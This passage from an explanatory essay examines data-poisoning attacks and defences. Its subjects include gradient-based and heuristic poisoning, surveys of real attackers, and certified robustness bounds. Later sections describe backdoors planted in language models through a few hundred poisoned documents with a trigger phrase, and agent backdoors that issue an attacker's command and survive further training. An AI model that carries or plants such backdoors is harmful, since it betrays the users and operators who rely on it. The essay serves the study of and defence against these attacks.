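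Witches' Brew, by Geiping and colleagues, alters the poisoned images until training on them pushes the network in nearly the same direction as an update that would make it misclassify the chosen image. This method, called gradient matching, doesn't follow the course of training. It worked on networks trained from scratch on ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million photographs. Like the label-flipping attack, it optimises a substitute for the attacker's goal. Its success shows that the substitute is useful, but not that the poison is the best available.

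### Gradients through a whole training run

An availability attack has to damage predictions on inputs the attacker has never seen, and deep networks resisted such attacks for longer. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) achieved a large drop in accuracy by calculating the exact gradient of the trained model's error through every training step. They take the attack setting from Huber's contamination model in statistics, not from machine teaching, but they solve the same bilevel problem of changing the data to make the trained model as bad as possible.

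The REPLAY algorithm saves the model's state at a few points during training and recreates the other states by rerunning the steps between them. For a run of 1,024 steps, one setting stores on the order of 20 states and takes about as many training steps as 11 full runs. Another stores around 64 states but takes only about as many steps as three full runs. This computation produces a single gradient, and the attack needs a new one every time it adjusts the poison.

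The gradients were often useless at first, because a tiny change in the data could change the result of training erratically. Engstrom and colleagues made training smoother by changing the network, such as by replacing one kind of pooling layer and scaling down the final output. A real attacker couldn't change the victim's network this way, so the researchers also tested the finished poison on an ordinary network.

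The experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the 40,000 training images (2.5%) with any valid images and labels. Accuracy on new images fell from 92.4% to 78%. On the ordinary network, it fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, slightly below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches with clean data.

The strongest earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same rules. Its creators had reported a larger drop, but without requiring valid pixel values. Gradient Cancelling finds a bad model, then looks for data that would make the learner produce it. Mei and Zhu's attacker similarly starts from a target model. Engstrom and colleagues did better by increasing the error directly, without choosing a target model.

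They also calculated gradients for models with up to two billion parameters, but used those gradients to select helpful training data. The poisoning result comes from a short training run on small images, and the attacker's images had to be valid but not inconspicuous.

The attack also isn't provably optimal. Its objective isn't convex, so the search can stop at a local optimum, and for simplicity it always replaces the same 1,000 images instead of choosing the most useful ones. *Pick Your Poison* doesn't establish optimality for language models either, because it shows that its attack beats random examples but not how far the attack is from the optimum.

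Anyone who uses an attack to estimate the worst case can underestimate it. Before 2025, a defender who relied on Gradient Cancelling would have concluded that poisoning 2.5% of this data set lowers accuracy by less than one point. The true worst case was a drop of at least 14 points.

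## Does the optimal attacker resemble a real one?

In Mei and Zhu's 2015 experiments, the attacker can change every measurement of every wine in one test and every feature of every email in the other, but not the labels. The formulation lets features take any value, so it allows impossible emails, such as one in which −2% of the words are "credit".

A real spammer writes spam but can't edit other people's mail. The optimised attack requires doing both, because it lowers the frequency of "credit" in spam and raises it in legitimate emails. Anyone who can edit those legitimate emails has probably already broken into the training database, and may have simpler ways to get spam through.

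Even with this much freedom, optimising the attack only saved effort. The crude alternatives also brought the attacker risk to zero, but the optimised ones needed 28% less effort on the wines and 41% less on the emails. Those savings matter only if effort corresponds to something the attacker cares about, such as the chance of getting caught.

### Small changes that stand out

Effort is a poor guide to detection when it measures only the size of a change. The 172-day addition to the Lake Mendota record is an example for absolute changes. Squaring the changes worked better there, but it can also fail. In a table of 100 people's ages, changing one age from 30 to −1 is a change of 31 in absolute terms and 961 in squared terms. Making everyone four years older is a change of 400 in absolute terms and 1,600 in squared terms. The negative age is the smaller change by both measures, but a simple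 check for impossible values would catch it.

Zhu acknowledged part of this problem in 2018, when he noted that the right measure of distance for test-time attacks depends on the application, and that attackers often use a standard formula for mathematical convenience.

He also listed as a limitation that the control version adds up the costs of separate steps. The risk of raising suspicion often doesn't add up that way. If a website reviews any account after its fifth odd edit, the first four edits carry almost no risk, but the fifth may expose all five. A fixed cost per edit can't represent this, though an analyst could work around it by including the number of past edits in the system's state.

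The lack of a defender is a bigger gap. Zhu conceded that research on these attacks is "largely non-game theoretic", with some exceptions. The 2015 formulation is technically a game in which the attacker moves first and the learner responds, but the learner can only respond by training on the data it receives. A defender who inspects the data changes which attack is best. If an analyst deletes every Lake Mendota count above the record of 161 days, the analyst loses one data point to the 172-day attack and the slope returns to roughly −0.1. Against this analyst, the attacker should have spread the changes out, and the analyst might prepare for that as well.

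### When a cruder attack does as well

Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021), in *The Hammer and the Nut*, tested whether an attacker needs bilevel optimisation when the victim is a linear classifier. Their heuristic puts poisoned points where genuine examples of one class are most common and labels them as another class. If the classifier separates 4s from 0s, for example, the poison could be typical-looking 4s labelled as 0s.

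The heuristic builds each point by blending a few real images and adjusting the proportions. For handwritten digits, this means choosing 15 numbers instead of 784 pixel values. The attacker doesn't train the victim's model and needs only a sample of similar data, not the victim's training set.

Cinà and colleagues compared the heuristic with two bilevel attacks, including the 2012 attack by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov. They used pairs of digits, with 400 clean training images, and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as frogs and ships, with 300. The heuristic lowered accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when the classifier was weakly regularised.

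The heuristic was also much faster than the bilevel attacks. With poison making up 20% of the training data, the heuristic took about 11 seconds on the digits, while the bilevel attacks took between two and eight minutes. Against logistic regression on the CIFAR-10 images, the heuristic took less than nine seconds, while the slowest bilevel runs took nearly five hours.

This is a criticism of bilevel attacks as a class, and the experiments didn't include Mei and Zhu's method. The experiments also covered only availability attacks, in which any damage counts as success. Mei and Zhu's attacker wants a particular model, such as one in which only alcohol affects a wine's quality. Mislabelled points in a crowded region wouldn't produce that model.

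Where the heuristic won, the bilevel searches had probably failed to find the best poison, since an optimal attack can't lose to a heuristic on the objective it optimizes.

### What real attackers do

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found none in which attackers had used gradients, the calculations behind most optimised attacks. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked more closely at a few of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

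Apruzzese and colleagues also examined a contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might prefer the faster approach, but researchers usually measure an attacker's effort only in queries. Of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human labour. Mei and Zhu's effort function also measures changes to the data but not the time and money needed to make them.

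This evidence mostly concerns attackers who disguise inputs to a finished model, not attackers who poison training data, and a database of incidents contains only those that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their point for systems that detect network intrusions, but adds no new incidents.

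For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about what attackers could access. Outsiders had no access to the training data in 71.6% of cases, and the data was public in 6.6%. Of 16 poisoning papers they considered, 13 assumed that the attacker alters 10–30% of the training data, and the other three assumed more. They estimated that at most about 11% of participants took that large a share of their data from public sources. Mei and Zhu's attacker is even further from these conditions because it may alter every item, although it can succeed with a small change to each.

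The survey doesn't rule out poisoning. Among participants who kept their training data closed, 10% had taken more than three-quarters of it from public sources, where an attacker might already have changed it. Nearly half of all participants fine-tuned models made by others, which gives attackers another way in. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that poisoned data sets and ready-made models can lead coding agents to run malicious code.

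Public data can also be cheap to poison. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examines large image collections that consist of lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses belong to expired domains, and whoever buys a domain controls what later users download from it. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. This attacker needs no special skill, but can't choose which images are available or change their captions. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on such a data set. After they warned the maintainers of the ten collections they studied, six adopted checks that reveal whether an image has changed.

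The known incidents are crude. Cinà and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting offensive messages in 2016 after users fed it similar material. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) described a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that posts false stories for AI companies to collect. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated a claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies, though this may not have involved training data, since a search summary can draw on current web pages. Neither case required anyone to know the learner's objective or differentiate it.

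Researchers' tests also suggest that poisoning can be cheap. According to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026), the security lecturer Katie Paxton-Fear poisoned an openly available model in about an hour for less than $100.

### A fixed number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that simple poison can work on large models. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments), that is 260 million tokens, which few attackers could plant.

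Souly and colleagues fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They ran each configuration three times, training 72 models.

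The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. In fine-tuning, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

The gibberish in these documents was random, so generating it took no optimisation, surrogate model or gradients. This supports the objection that an attacker can do serious damage without solving Mei and Zhu's problem. But Souly and colleagues didn't test optimised documents, so their result doesn't show how much optimisation would help. An optimised attack might need far fewer than 250 documents, and *Pick Your Poison* found that optimised examples often beat random ones.

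Souly and colleagues tested only simple backdoors, and they didn't test whether these would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. One backdoor made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The experiments also started with the poison already in the training set.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) fills two of these gaps. It tested a more complex backdoor, which makes an AI agent issue the attacker's chosen command, and followed it through several stages of clean training. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), gives the main results. The backdoor survived, and larger models were more vulnerable. With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the agent built on the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the command in 92.7% of triggered tests.

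A test counted as a success if any of 32 attempts contained the command, and an 8% chance on each independent attempt would produce that figure. The poison also took up far more text. On a corpus of 100 billion tokens, the size used in the study's lower-dose tests of the same model, 0.1% is about 100 million tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 250 documents. The headline result therefore shows that a backdoor can persist, but not that 250 documents are enough to create a persistent one.

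### A found attack and a guarantee

A defender could ignore most of this evidence if they had a proof that no data set in A, the collection the attacker can choose from, does more than a certain amount of damage. That limit would apply to any attacker who chooses from A, whether by computing gradients or by guessing.

The argument holds only for attackers who stay within A. A proof about changes to 1% of a company's emails doesn't apply to a supplier who delivers an already poisoned model. The proof must also cover every data set in A, which running an attack doesn't do. If a local search finds poison that lowers accuracy by 5 points, the worst case is at least 5 points but could be 40. If someone also proves that no permitted poison can lower accuracy by more than 12 points, the worst case lies between 5 and 12, and the defender can plan for 12.

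A provably optimal attack also sets an upper bound on what a real attacker can achieve. The Lake Mendota attack has an exact solution, so nobody can hide the warming trend by changing the counts by less than about 172 days in total. Most attacks in this field have not been proven optimal.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) uses the KKT conditions to obtain a guarantee. Like Mei and Zhu, Gosch and colleagues apply the conditions to a support vector machine. Some of the resulting equations multiply two unknowns, which makes the best attack hard to find. They replace those products with upper and lower limits, and express the remaining either-or conditions with variables that equal 0 or 1. Standard software can solve the resulting problem and prove that the solution is optimal.

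The limits allow the attacker slightly too much, so the calculation covers every permitted attack and some impossible ones. If none of these attacks can change a prediction, no permitted poisoning can. The guarantee extends to very wide neural networks because, with a suitable training objective, they behave almost exactly like a certain support vector machine.

Gosch and colleagues tested the method on networks that classify linked items, such as papers that cite one another. It certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly alter every labelled item. The calculation grows quickly with the number of labelled items. With 20 of them, certifying each prediction requires solving a problem with 541 variables. By the same formula, the 1,600 wines would require about 2.6 million variables, 3,200 of which must be either 0 or 1. The guarantee also becomes looser as the permitted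 changes grow.

Their paper criticises Mei and Zhu by name for deriving a similar problem but solving it only heuristically, to produce attacks, and not using it to certify predictions. Mei and Zhu did report a convexity proof for their attack on the support vector machine. But even an attack that truly minimises risk plus effort for one target model doesn't show which predictions are safe from other attacks.

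Zhu later helped to prove a different kind of guarantee. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, studied learners that add random noise so that no single training item has much influence on the model. Changing one item can raise or lower the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. The technique was designed for privacy, but it also limits poisoning. If J is the attacker risk averaged over the noise, and the attacker changes k items, then

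J(D) ≥ e^(−kε) × J(D₀).

The proof works by changing the items one at a time. Each change can lower the risk to no less than e^(−ε) times its previous value, so k changes can lower it to no less than e^(−kε) times its original value. With ε = 0.1, an attacker must change at least 7 items to halve the risk and at least 24 to cut it to a tenth. These limits hold for any attack, even if the attacker knows the whole data set and everything about the learner except the noise it will draw.

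The protection fades quickly as k grows. In one test with ε = 0.1 and 317 training items, Ma and colleagues' attack reached an average risk of 3.43 by changing 10 items and 1.20 by changing all 317. For 317 changes the bound is practically zero, so the lowest achievable risk could be anywhere from almost zero to 1.20. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be too loose, because it doesn't depend on how the particular learner works, or that their attack may be too weak.

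The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed would be far too many for a guarantee of this strength. At ε = 0.1, the formula would allow 250 changes to cut the attacker risk to less than a billionth of its original value. To guarantee that 250 poisoned documents couldn't halve the risk, ε would have to be below about 0.003. That would require much more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.
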